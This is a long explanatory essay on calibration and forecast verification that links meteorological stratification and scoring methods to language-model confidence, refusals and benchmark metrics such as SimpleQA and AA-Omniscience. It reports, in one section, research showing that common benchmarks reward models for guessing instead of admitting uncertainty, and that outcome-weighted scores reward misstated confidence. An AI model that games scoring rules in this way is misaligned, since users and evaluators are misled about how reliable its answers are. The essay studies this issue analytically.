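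Ulrich Hoffrage, one of the three researchers behind the 1991 city experiments, later showed how much this decision matters. *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* (2006), which he wrote with Hertwig, describes a study in which Austrian students judged which of two US cities was larger. Ten students compared cities drawn at random from all those with over 200,000 inhabitants, and ten others compared cities drawn from those with over 400,000.

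| Cities drawn from | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200,000 inhabitants | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 |
| Over 400,000 inhabitants | 73.6% | 61.5% | +12.1 |

Both samples were random, yet the second produced almost as much overconfidence as the selected questions had in 1991. The groups were small, but another 40 students showed the same contrast on pairs that the experimenter had arranged. One reason is that a familiar name is a good cue when the list includes smaller, obscure cities. Among the largest cities, a familiar name is a less reliable cue, but students recognise more of the names and become more confident.

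The 1991 experiments had the same weakness. The football cue was right in about 90% of the pairs it applied to among German cities with over 100,000 inhabitants, but in only 65% among those with over 300,000. Hoffrage and Hertwig write that the 1991 team didn't know this when it designed the experiments. They admit they don't know how an experimenter can find the right reference class or its size.

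They suggest some partial solutions. Researchers can use a small, complete class, such as all the countries in Africa, or study an artificial environment where they control what participants learn. They can also count how often people come across each city. People probably compare large cities more often than small ones, so drawing every pair with equal probability may not represent the comparisons people make.

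In the 1940s, Brunswik had avoided the need for a list. An experimenter accompanied a student through her day in Berkeley, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The questions covered the things around her in proportion to how often she encountered them, so they were representative of her days but not necessarily of anyone else's.

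## How do meteorologists judge forecasts in separate groups of cases?

Meteorologists group past forecasts by something they knew before the weather occurred, such as the season, the place or the prevailing weather pattern, and score each group separately. They call this stratification. Psychologists had to construct random samples of questions, but a weather service gets a new case every day and records it, so meteorologists have long experience dividing such records into groups.

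Meteorologists group cases because forecasts are better in some conditions than in others. As Richling, Grieger and Rust explain in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, stable weather patterns can be easier to predict than changeable ones, and a year-round average doesn't show this. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that the US National Weather Service's rain probabilities were fairly well calibrated overall, with some differences between the cool and warm seasons and between computer and human forecasts.

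### Two ways to split one record

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, start from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which gives the frequency of every combination of the two. If f is the forecast probability and x is what happened, the joint distribution splits in two ways:

p(f, x) = p(x | f) × p(f)

p(f, x) = p(f | x) × p(x)

The first line, the calibration-refinement factorization, groups cases by forecast. It gives how often the event followed each forecast and how often the forecaster issued that forecast. The second line, the likelihood-base rate factorization, groups cases by outcome.

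Both factorizations apply to the ten answers in the first table of calibration errors, with a correct answer as the event. Grouping by confidence shows that four of the five answers at 0.9 were correct. Grouping by outcome shows that four of the seven correct answers had a confidence of 0.9, compared with one of the three wrong ones. Selecting answers by confidence changes only the factor p(f), which leaves the calibration unchanged, while selecting them by correctness changes only the factor p(x), which changes the calibration too.

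### The three parts of a Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of the event after that forecast. Lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency, and higher is better. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall frequency. For the ten answers, a is 0.7:

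| Confidence | Share of answers | Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 | 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016 | 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 | 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009 |
| Total | | | 0.046 | 0.030 |

The uncertainty term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the score is 0.046 − 0.030 + 0.21 = 0.226, as before. The square root of the reliability term is the RMS calibration error.

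*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) relays a way to read these terms as improvements in the score. Replacing each confidence with the observed accuracy at that confidence lowers the score from 0.226 to 0.18, and this improvement of 0.046 is the reliability term. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.7 would score 0.21. The corrected confidences score 0.030 lower than that, and this difference is the resolution.

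The identity is exact only if all the forecasts in each group have the same value. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, sorts each agent's 350 predictions into ten bins that can hold different values, and the score calculated from its three terms differs from the directly computed score by up to about 0.002.

Murphy extended the framework in 1995 to stratify cases by an outside variable, as Baldwin (2023) recounts in *Application of Multi-Dimensional Stratification in Forecast Verification*. If that variable, s, is the season, one studies p(f, x | s), the joint distribution of f and x given the season. Both factorizations and all three terms then apply within each season, so opposite errors in summer and winter no longer cancel. Baldwin extends the method to several variables at once.

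The Brier score of the whole record is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by size. The score's three parts don't average this way, so pooling the groups can make a forecaster look skilful for using common knowledge.

### Skill that comes from pooling

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather, so the best possible forecast is each island's usual range of temperatures. Daily maximum temperatures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on both islands, but the mean is α on the first island and −α on the second. The event to forecast is a daily maximum above zero.

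Meteorologists usually compare a forecast with a reference that always gives the event's average frequency. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the forecast's Brier score divided by the reference's, so 0 means no improvement. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days with 100 random forecasts for each. The calculation is simpler if the forecaster states each island's exact frequency every day:

| α | Event frequency, island 1 | Event frequency, island 2 | Brier score | Pooled skill score | Pooled AUROC |
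|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.213 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.133 | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | 0.022 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

On either island alone, the skill score is always 0 and the AUROC is always 0.5. The pooled scores rise because the reference forecast is 50% everywhere, regardless of the island. Pooling inflates the forecasts' apparent ability to tell one case from another. It doesn't affect their calibration, which is perfect on each island and on both together.

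The same thing happens when researchers pool benchmarks. On five of the question sets described earlier, the average accuracy of 11 models ranged from 52% to 96%. If a model had these accuracies and stated each set's average as its confidence on every question in that set, it would have an AUROC of 0.77 on an equal mix of the five sets. Yet its confidence would not distinguish right from wrong answers within any set. Similarly, Moran and Whiting found that models' predictions of their own success looked much less informative without the questions on which all models agreed.

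Pooling also gives some groups more influence than others. In a second example, Hamill and Juras used the equitable threat score, which rates yes-or-no forecasts from 1 for perfect to about 0 for random. Forecasts were no better than random on one island (a score of about 0) and good on the other (0.42). The event was similarly rare on both islands, and the pooled score was 0.19. When the event became about nine times as common on the second island, that island's score rose to 0.53 and the pooled score rose to 0.50, so the first island had little effect on the pooled score.

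They then checked real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the mainland United States, for January and February from 1979 to 2003. The pooled score was about 0.415. When they sorted places into six groups by how often such rain falls and averaged the groups' scores, weighted by group size, the result was about 0.28. Part of this gap arises because the pooled score gives more weight to wet places, which someone who mainly cares about heavy rain may want.

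Richling and colleagues calculate each group's contribution to a pooled skill score. A group's weight is its share of the cases multiplied by the ratio of the reference forecast's error in that group to the reference forecast's overall error. In one of their invented examples, two groups are equally large, but the reference forecast's error is ten times higher in the second. Raising the first group's skill score from 0.15 to 0.58 raises the overall score only from 0.09 to 0.13, while a similar improvement in the second group raises the overall score to 0.51.

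Hamill and Juras recommend scoring groups with similar event frequencies separately, then averaging the scores if a single number is needed. Another option is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. They also advise checking that a forecast with no skill gets a score of zero before trusting other scores.

### The forecaster's dilemma

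People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were tried for not warning the public, and a higher court acquitted them in 2015.

A forecaster who expects to be judged only on days when a storm came has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose storms come on 10% of days and nobody can predict which. An honest forecaster says 10% every day, and an alarmist says 100%. Over all days, the honest forecaster's Brier score is 0.09 and the alarmist's is 0.90, where lower is better. On storm days alone, the honest forecaster scores 0.81 and the alarmist scores a perfect 0.

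*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that a useful forecast can lose to a bad one in the same way. In its simulation, the outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and noise, with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. The "unconditional" forecaster always forecasts the long-run average, zero. The "extremist" knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it.

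| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all cases | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The highest 5% of outcomes average about 2.1. On average, two thirds of that is noise that happened to be high, so the perfect forecaster predicts about 0.7 in these cases and misses by 1.4. The extremist predicts about 3.2 and misses by only 1.1. The dilemma is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small enough, the perfect forecaster did better than the extremist even in the extreme cases.

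Grouping the same cases by forecast reveals the extremist's error. Outcomes average 1 when the perfect forecaster predicts 1, but they also average 1 when the extremist predicts 3.5, and this error of 2.5 appears in every group. Grouping by forecast works because a forecaster can allow for anything known in advance, including the forecast itself, but not for noise that hasn't happened yet. Grouping by outcome sorts the cases partly by their noise. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that dividing cases by outcome biases the evaluation even of a calibrated forecast, as when a shop reviews its strawberry demand forecasts for the days it ran out.

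The dilemma can also reverse the ranking of real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model whose parameters and volatility could change over time scored best. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, a simpler model with fixed parameters scored better. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense.

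If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best on average by multiplying the true probability of each outcome by its weight and rescaling the results to total 1. If right answers get a quarter of the weight of wrong ones, a model with an 80% chance of being right does best to report 50%, which was also its accuracy after selection by correctness in the earlier example. If only wrong answers count, it does best to report 0%. Judging forecasters only on storms rewards them for overstating the chance of a storm. For the same reason, a benchmark that keeps the questions models fail, like HLE, rewards underconfidence.

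### Scores that emphasise extremes

Someone who cares mainly about extremes can use a threshold-weighted score instead. The usual score for a forecast of a quantity, such as temperature, is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The weighted version counts some thresholds more than others:

score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) depends on the threshold, not on the outcome. To focus on heat, a city could count only thresholds above 35 degrees. A day that reached 25 degrees would still affect the score, because a forecaster who had given a 60% chance of more than 35 degrees would be penalized for the false alarm.

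With weight only on thresholds above 1.64, the simulated perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. Lower is better, so the ranking is again correct. But Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was better. If no outcome reaches the threshold, the forecaster who gave extremes the lower probability gets the better weighted score.

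Because an answer that is either right or wrong has no scale of thresholds, the closest equivalent is to give more weight to important questions, such as those about drug doses. If the weights depend only on what is known before the answers are graded, an honest probability is still the best one to report.

### When grouping by the forecast misleads

Many weather forecasts are ensembles, in which a weather service runs its model, say, 50 times with slightly different starting conditions. To check ensembles, meteorologists rank each observed value among the corresponding forecast values. If the observations behave like draws from the same distribution as the forecast values, every rank is equally likely, and a histogram of the ranks is flat.

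A flat rank histogram doesn't prove that an ensemble is reliable, because opposite errors can cancel. Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, therefore suggested dividing the forecasts into groups and checking each group separately. But Siegert, Bröcker and Kantz (2012), in *Rank Histograms of Stratified Monte Carlo Ensembles*, found that the grouping alone can make a reliable ensemble look unreliable.

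An ensemble with one member shows why. Suppose the forecast value and the observation are independent draws from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero, so the observation is lower half the time. Among the cases where the forecast value is above zero, the observation is lower 75% of the time, because it is always lower when it is below zero and lower half the time when it isn't. This is regression to the mean again, since the forecast values in this group are high partly because of luck that doesn't affect the observation.

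Lerch and colleagues' advice to group by forecast still holds for a stated probability. But an ensemble is a small sample from the distribution it represents, so grouping cases by ensemble also groups them by sampling error. The same applies to confidence that researchers compute from a model's repeated answers. Suppose that, for each question, the model's rate of answering "yes" over endless samples equals the probability that "yes" is correct, and that these rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. If the model answers "yes" in all ten samples, the measured confidence is 100%, but "yes" is correct only 11 times in 12. The 100% would mislead a user who relied on it, but the error comes from the small number of samples, and taking more would reduce it.

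Bellier, Zin and Bontron (2017), in *Sample Stratification in Verification of Ensemble Forecasts of Continuous Scalar Variables*, compare grouping cases by forecast, by observation and by an outside variable. Grouping by observation makes the rank histograms of calibrated forecasts clearly uneven. They recommend grouping by forecast for these histograms and using a graphical test to check for the distortions that Siegert and colleagues described.

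*Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence* (Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue, 2020) describes two ways to avoid these distortions. One is to group cases by something outside the ensemble that was available at forecast time, such as a wind forecast. The other is to group them by the average of the observation and all the ensemble members. This average uses the outcome, but it treats the observation exactly like the members, so every rank stays equally likely if the ensemble is reliable.

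The researchers tested five-day temperature forecasts at six European stations over four winters. At Beauvais in France, the overall histogram passed the test for flatness, with a p-value of about 0.23. The forecasts also passed when grouped by wind, but they failed when grouped by temperature, with a p-value near 0.01, and seemed too cold in warm conditions. This result is suggestive at best, because the researchers tried two groupings at each station, and twelve independent tests of reliable forecasts would produce at least one p-value of 0.01 or less about one time in nine. The evidence was much stronger at Salla in Finland, where the forecasts were too warm, but only in cold conditions.

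### From weather to question sets

Most of these rules carry over to language models. Evaluators can group questions by topic, language or stated confidence, but grouping them by whether the model was right would make even a calibrated model look miscalibrated. They can compare a model's confidence on each benchmark with a constant confidence on that benchmark, so that differences in average difficulty between benchmarks don't count as skill. They should also report how many groupings they tried.

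The comparison with weather forecasting breaks down because a weather station records every day, whatever the weather, while people choose or write the questions in a benchmark. If they kept questions because models got them wrong, sorting the questions by topic afterwards doesn't correct for that selection, since the questions within each topic were still chosen by outcome.

Evaluators also have no equivalent of a climate record for a new language model. Hamill and Juras had 25 winters of rainfall data, and they still recommend estimating the usual frequency from separate data where possible. With 50 questions on a topic and an observed accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 13 points either way. Results from older models help less than past weather records do, because accuracy on a topic depends on the model, while the frequency of rain in a place is the same for every forecaster.

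Even a long record would help only while conditions stayed similar. Bröcker and Ben Bouallègue point out that all statistical evaluation of forecasts needs some stability over time to link past performance to future performance, which is partly why they used only winter data. A company that puts a model into a new product cannot restrict its record to similar conditions in this way until it has seen what the new users ask.

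## What does calibration mean when a model declines some questions?

A model that declines some questions is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on the questions it attempts, called the answered subset. Whether a model that is calibrated on the full set of questions stays calibrated on the answered subset depends on what makes it decline.

A calibrated model that declines every question on which its confidence is below a threshold stays calibrated on the questions it answers, because whether it answers depends only on its confidence. With a threshold of 70%, its accuracy on the answered questions equals its mean confidence on them, which is at least 70%.

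A model that declines questions below a confidence threshold is sure to stay calibrated on the rest only if it is calibrated at each level of confidence, not just on average. Suppose a model gives half of its answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 50% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%. If it declines every question on which its confidence is below 70%, only the first half remains, and the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

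A model must decide whether to decline a question using the same confidence it shows the user. The CALIBER models described earlier give one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. If such a model declined based on the first and reported the second, it would stay calibrated only if the second already took the first into account.

### Declining for other reasons

Models also decline because of a question's topic, because they were trained to refuse certain requests, or because a separate program flags an answer as doubtful. Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 medical questions, all with a confidence of 0.8. If it gets 70 of the history questions and 90 of the medical ones right, it is calibrated on the 200 together.

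| What the model declines | Answers given | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Medicine | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| History | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Answers that an error detector flags | 164 | 144 | 0.88 | −0.08 |

If a company trains this model to refuse medical questions, perhaps out of caution, the model becomes overconfident on the questions it still answers. The error detector in the last row flags 20 of the 40 wrong answers and 16 of the 160 right ones. Declining the flagged questions makes the remaining answers more accurate, but the model still reports 80% confidence, so it is now underconfident.

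The remedy is to make the model's confidence reflect the detector's output. Unflagged answers should get a confidence of 0.88, and flagged answers should get 0.44 because 16 of the 36 are right. With a threshold between these two values, the model would decline the same questions and be calibrated.

### What the refusals on SimpleQA hide

The SimpleQA results that Wei and colleagues published in 2024 show how uncertain a model's accuracy can be when it declines questions. The last column below gives the lowest and highest accuracy each model could have had if it had answered every question and got none or all of the declined ones right.

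| Model | Right | Declined | Right among attempts | Possible accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 38.6% | 38.2–39.2% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 47.0% | 42.7–51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 44.5% | 28.9–63.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 39.6% | 38.8% | 23.5–63.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 20.6% | 5.1–80.4% |

(The paper prints 38.0% for GPT-4o's attempts, which must be a slip, because a model can't be right on a smaller share of its attempts than of all questions.)

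Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right more often than GPT-4o when it answered, but this doesn't show that it knew more, because GPT-4o attempted nearly every question, including the kind Claude declined. Claude would have matched GPT-4o's overall accuracy by answering the questions it declined and getting about 27% to 29% of them right. If Claude tended to decline questions it was less likely to get right, its accuracy on those would have been below 44.5%. Its accuracy on the whole set would then have been between 28.9% and 44.5%, a range that includes GPT-4o's result.

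Suppose instead that GPT-4o had declined its least certain answers until it, like Claude, answered only 65% of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions would have reached Claude's 44.5% if at most 27% of the answers it withdrew were right. The published table doesn't show whether its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well enough for that.

Calibration is just as hard to compare when two models answer different subsets of the questions. One model may have a lower calibration error than another because it declined the questions where its confidence was unreliable, while the other attempted them. SimpleQA's published calibration curves avoid this problem because Wei and colleagues used a different prompt for them, one that asked for a best guess and a confidence. This also means the curves don't describe the answers users would see from a model that is free to decline.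 One of the four models in those curves, o1-mini, declined 28.5% of the questions in the main test.

### Forcing answers and sharing questions

Evaluators can remove the bounds by asking for a best guess on every question, or narrow them a lot by asking for one on a random sample of the declined questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined about 1,500 questions. If evaluators forced an answer to 200 of these and 25% were right, the margin of error would be about 6 points on the declined questions and 2 points on the whole set. The 35-point range would shrink to about 4 points. Evaluators could also record a confidence with each forced answer to measure calibration on all the questions as well as on the answered subset. However, a forced guess may differ from the model's leading candidate when it declined, and requiring an answer may change how the model states its confidence.

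Another option is to compare two models only on questions that both attempted. GPT-4o attempted 99% of SimpleQA, so the questions it shares with Claude 3.5 Sonnet are almost exactly the ones Claude attempted. Claude got 44.5% of its attempted questions right, so GPT-4o would have been more accurate on them if it got a higher share right.

Questions that both models answer are less suitable for comparing calibration. Claude's refusals, like the error detector above, are a signal that doesn't come from GPT-4o's own confidence. If Claude declines questions that are harder than GPT-4o's confidence suggests, GPT-4o looks less overconfident on the shared questions than on the full set. Adding a third model would change the shared questions and therefore the measured calibration of the first two models.

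### How much should a model answer?

Selective prediction is the study of systems that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering raises coverage and usually raises risk. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve.

For the ten answers in the first table of calibration errors, giving only those with a confidence of 0.9 results in 50% coverage and 20% risk. Adding the answers at 0.7 raises coverage to 90% and risk to 33%. Adding the last answer, which was right despite its confidence of 0.5, lowers risk to 30%. If a model is calibrated, an operator can predict its risk before grading anything, as 1 minus the mean confidence of the answers given. Here the predictions would have been 10%, 19% and 22%, all too low.

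The curve depends only on how the model's confidence ranks its answers. If a model halved all its confidences, its curve would stay the same but its calibration would change. A good curve is therefore not evidence that a model is calibrated. An operator who wants to choose a confidence threshold without labelled questions needs calibration as well as a good curve.

A threshold chosen on familiar questions may fail when users ask unfamiliar ones. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a model on SQuAD, a reading comprehension set, and tested it on a mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from other sets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, and it gave many of its wrong answers to them higher probabilities than right answers to familiar questions. When it declined the questions on which its own probabilities were lowest,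 it could answer 48% of the mixture at 80% accuracy. The researchers then trained a second model to predict the first model's errors, using some unfamiliar questions from a different set than the one in the test. When the second model's predictions determined which questions to decline, the first model could answer 56% at the same accuracy.

The best signal for deciding when to decline can also change with the test data. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained small language models to find the names of people, organisations and places in company filings. They then tested the models on filings, financial news and tweets about general topics. On filings, the probability of the whole output was the best of five signals at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its AUROC fell to 0.66 on news and 0.63 on tweets. The probability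 of only the tokens that spell out a name had a lower AUROC on filings, 0.80, but a higher one on news, 0.69, and tweets, 0.72.

The researchers suspect that the output format is the cause. The model wrote its results as structured data, so most of the tokens were brackets and labels that it predicted with near certainty whatever the input. Those tokens may have masked its uncertainty about the names. An operator who chose the signal that worked best on filings would have chosen the wrong one for tweets.

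Declining worked very well on filings. When the smaller of the two language models processed only the 40% of sentences it was most confident about, the share with an error fell from 34% to under 2%. On news, the share fell from 59% to between 15% and 25%, but only when a small share of sentences was processed. On tweets, about 95% of sentences had an error, and no signal could be used to find a sizeable group without errors.

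A confidence signal can even have a low overall calibration error and still be unreliable on the questions the model answers. When Zheng and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among five sampled outputs, ECE was between 0.10 and 0.12 on all three kinds of text, compared with 0.36 to 0.41 when they used the probability of the name. But on news and tweets, the names with the highest agreement, which are the ones a strict threshold keeps, were right less often than names with somewhat lower agreement.

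*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022), by Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, proposes that a model should decline when its confidence is unreliable, rather than when it is low. The model might answer with a confidence of 0.5 if that number is accurate, but decline at 0.9 if its true chance of being correct could be far from 0.9. The researchers trained a separate network to select cases on which the original model would be calibrated, and used distorted training data to prepare this network for unfamiliar inputs. They tested the method on image classification and lung cancer risk prediction.

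This goal suits a doctor who wants to combine a probability with other evidence and can use an accurate 50%, but not someone who wants mostly right answers. It also allows errors in opposite directions to cancel. In the history and medicine example, a model that answers equal numbers of questions from each subject is perfectly calibrated at 0.8, although its confidence is off by 10 points on every question.

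### When guessing pays

Whether a model declines depends partly on how developers score it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". They imagine two similar models, one that correctly signals when it is unsure and one that guesses instead. The second scores higher, so developers who optimise for such benchmarks train models to guess. Kalai et al. argue that adding a few tests for false statements won't change this, and that the main benchmarks should stop penalising models for declining to answer.

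OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about the same research, gives a real example from SimpleQA. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

A model that answers every question, even by guessing, can still be calibrated if it gives its guesses a confidence of 10% and one in ten is right. The scoring rule affects whether a model answers, while calibration concerns the confidence it gives an answer. Many products show users only the answer, so users can't see when that confidence is low.

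Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty p for each wrong answer and giving zero for a refusal. If the chance of being right is q, answering earns q − (1 − q)p on average, which is above zero when

q > p / (1 + p)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 50%, and a penalty of 9 raises that threshold to 90%. A calibrated model can decide whether to answer by comparing its confidence with the threshold, while an overconfident model will answer too often.

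SimpleQA's own summary score, the F-score, is more lenient towards guesses. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempts, which equals twice the number of right answers divided by the combined number of questions and attempts. One more attempt raises the score, on average, if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.0, so any guess with a better than 17.5% chance of being right would have raised its score on average.

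### Three denominators for one word

AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The prompt tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models at launch.

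The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which sounds like the share of a model's answers that are wrong. It isn't. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the results page, the rate is

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The denominator of the hallucination rate is every question the model did not get right, and this choice greatly affects rankings. The table compares three models on the original questions. The accuracy and hallucination rates for the first two come from Jackson and colleagues, and those for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI.

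| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong among questions not right (the published rate) | Wrong among answers marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 88% | 43% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku is the most reliable of the three by the published rate and Gemini 3 Pro the least, but the order is reversed among the answers a user would see. The last column leaves out partly right answers. No model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions, so counting partly right answers would lower Haiku's figure to about 52%, still the highest. The DeepLearning.AI article defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, which can't be right for a model with 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%.

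The published hallucination rate estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, which helps in judging whether it declines questions it can't answer correctly. The share of answers that are wrong helps a user decide how far to trust an answer. Neither rate measures calibration, because neither uses the model's confidence. A model that answers every question with 95% confidence and gets 95% right is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because it answers the remaining 5% wrongly instead of declining. Like the storm-day scores in weather forecasting, the published rate groups cases by their outcome.

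By October 2026 the scores were much higher. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a net score of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, with 58% of answers right and a hallucination rate of 11%, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Two other models tied at a net score of 46 with very different mixes of right and wrong answers. Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Argon got about 48 right and 2 wrong and left the other 50 unanswered or partly answered. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 68 right and 22 wrong and left the other 10.

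The models tie only when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. Someone for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good should prefer Argon, and someone who can check answers easily should prefer Fable. If the models had to answer every question, Argon's accuracy could be anywhere from 48% to 98%, and Fable's from 68% to 78%.

Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score. Under this weighting, a model's score can fall when it replaces a refusal with a right answer. For example, a model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 refusals earns 8.36 points from the two parts. If it turns one refusal into a right answer, it earns 8.35. Its accuracy rises, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 22/32 to 22/31, because the denominator includes only wrong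 answers and refusals. The loss is tiny, but a sensible rule for rewarding honesty shouldn't lower a model's score for this change.

The hallucination rate also changes when the questions change. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for the model. A month later, on a revised question set, Argon's rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected or clarified faulty ones. The corrections may explain part of Argon's improvement. A model that answers only when it is nearly certain makes few real mistakes, so errors in the answer key can account for a large share of its apparent mistakes. Argon got about 7.5% of the old questions wrong, and wrong answers in the key for a few percent of the questions would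 have been enough to produce much of that.

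## Can a model be calibrated for each user?

A model can be calibrated for each user only roughly, because few people ask enough questions for developers to measure how often the model is right for them. Developers can instead calibrate a model within groups of questions, such as medical questions or questions in Portuguese. This helps a user to the extent that her questions are like the others in those groups.

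Calibration measured over all users together can hide large errors for individual users. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which two users each ask two questions and a model gives all four answers with 80% confidence. The first user asks about countries and gets two wrong answers, for a calibration error of 0.8. The second asks about politics and gets two right answers, for an error of 0.2.

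The paper gives the average error as 0.5, the mean of the two users' errors. But its definition of calibration error compares confidence with accuracy over all answers at the same confidence. Half of the four answers are right, so the pooled error by that definition is 0.3. This is smaller than the mean because the two users' errors have opposite signs and partly cancel.

Two answers are weak evidence of whether a model is calibrated for a user. Even if the model had an 80% chance of being right on each of the first user's questions, she would get two wrong answers 4% of the time through bad luck. A second example in the paper avoids this problem by stating the model's chances of being right directly. It has two groups, like the equal mix of type A and type B questions described earlier. The model's confidence is 0.8 in both groups, but its accuracy is 0.65 in one and 0.95 in the other, so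 it is calibrated overall but in neither group.

Manggala and colleagues therefore propose QA-calibration, which requires

P(correct | confidence = c, group = g) = c

for every confidence c and every group g. To form the groups, they turn each question and its answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then repeatedly split the collection so that similar pairs end up together. Within each group, they sort the answers into bins of about 50 or more and replace each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. On five question-answering benchmarks, this method and a variant for groups with little data improved calibration within groups by around 10% to 40%.

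### Guessing a user's subject from the first questions

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) showed the same problem earlier on real data, in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*. They found an ECE of 0.02 on five MMLU subjects combined, but the ECE was higher on each subject alone, and highest on virology, at about 0.07. They also tested LLaMA-65B on all 57 MMLU subjects, and most subjects had a higher ECE than all 57 combined.

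Some of that difference is noise from small groups. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 100 questions in a subject, all with confidences near 0.8, and an evaluator sorted them into ten bins of ten, the expected ECE would be about 0.10. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples affect their MMLU curves, but they found the same pattern on XNLI, a larger set that tests whether models can judge if one sentence follows from another.

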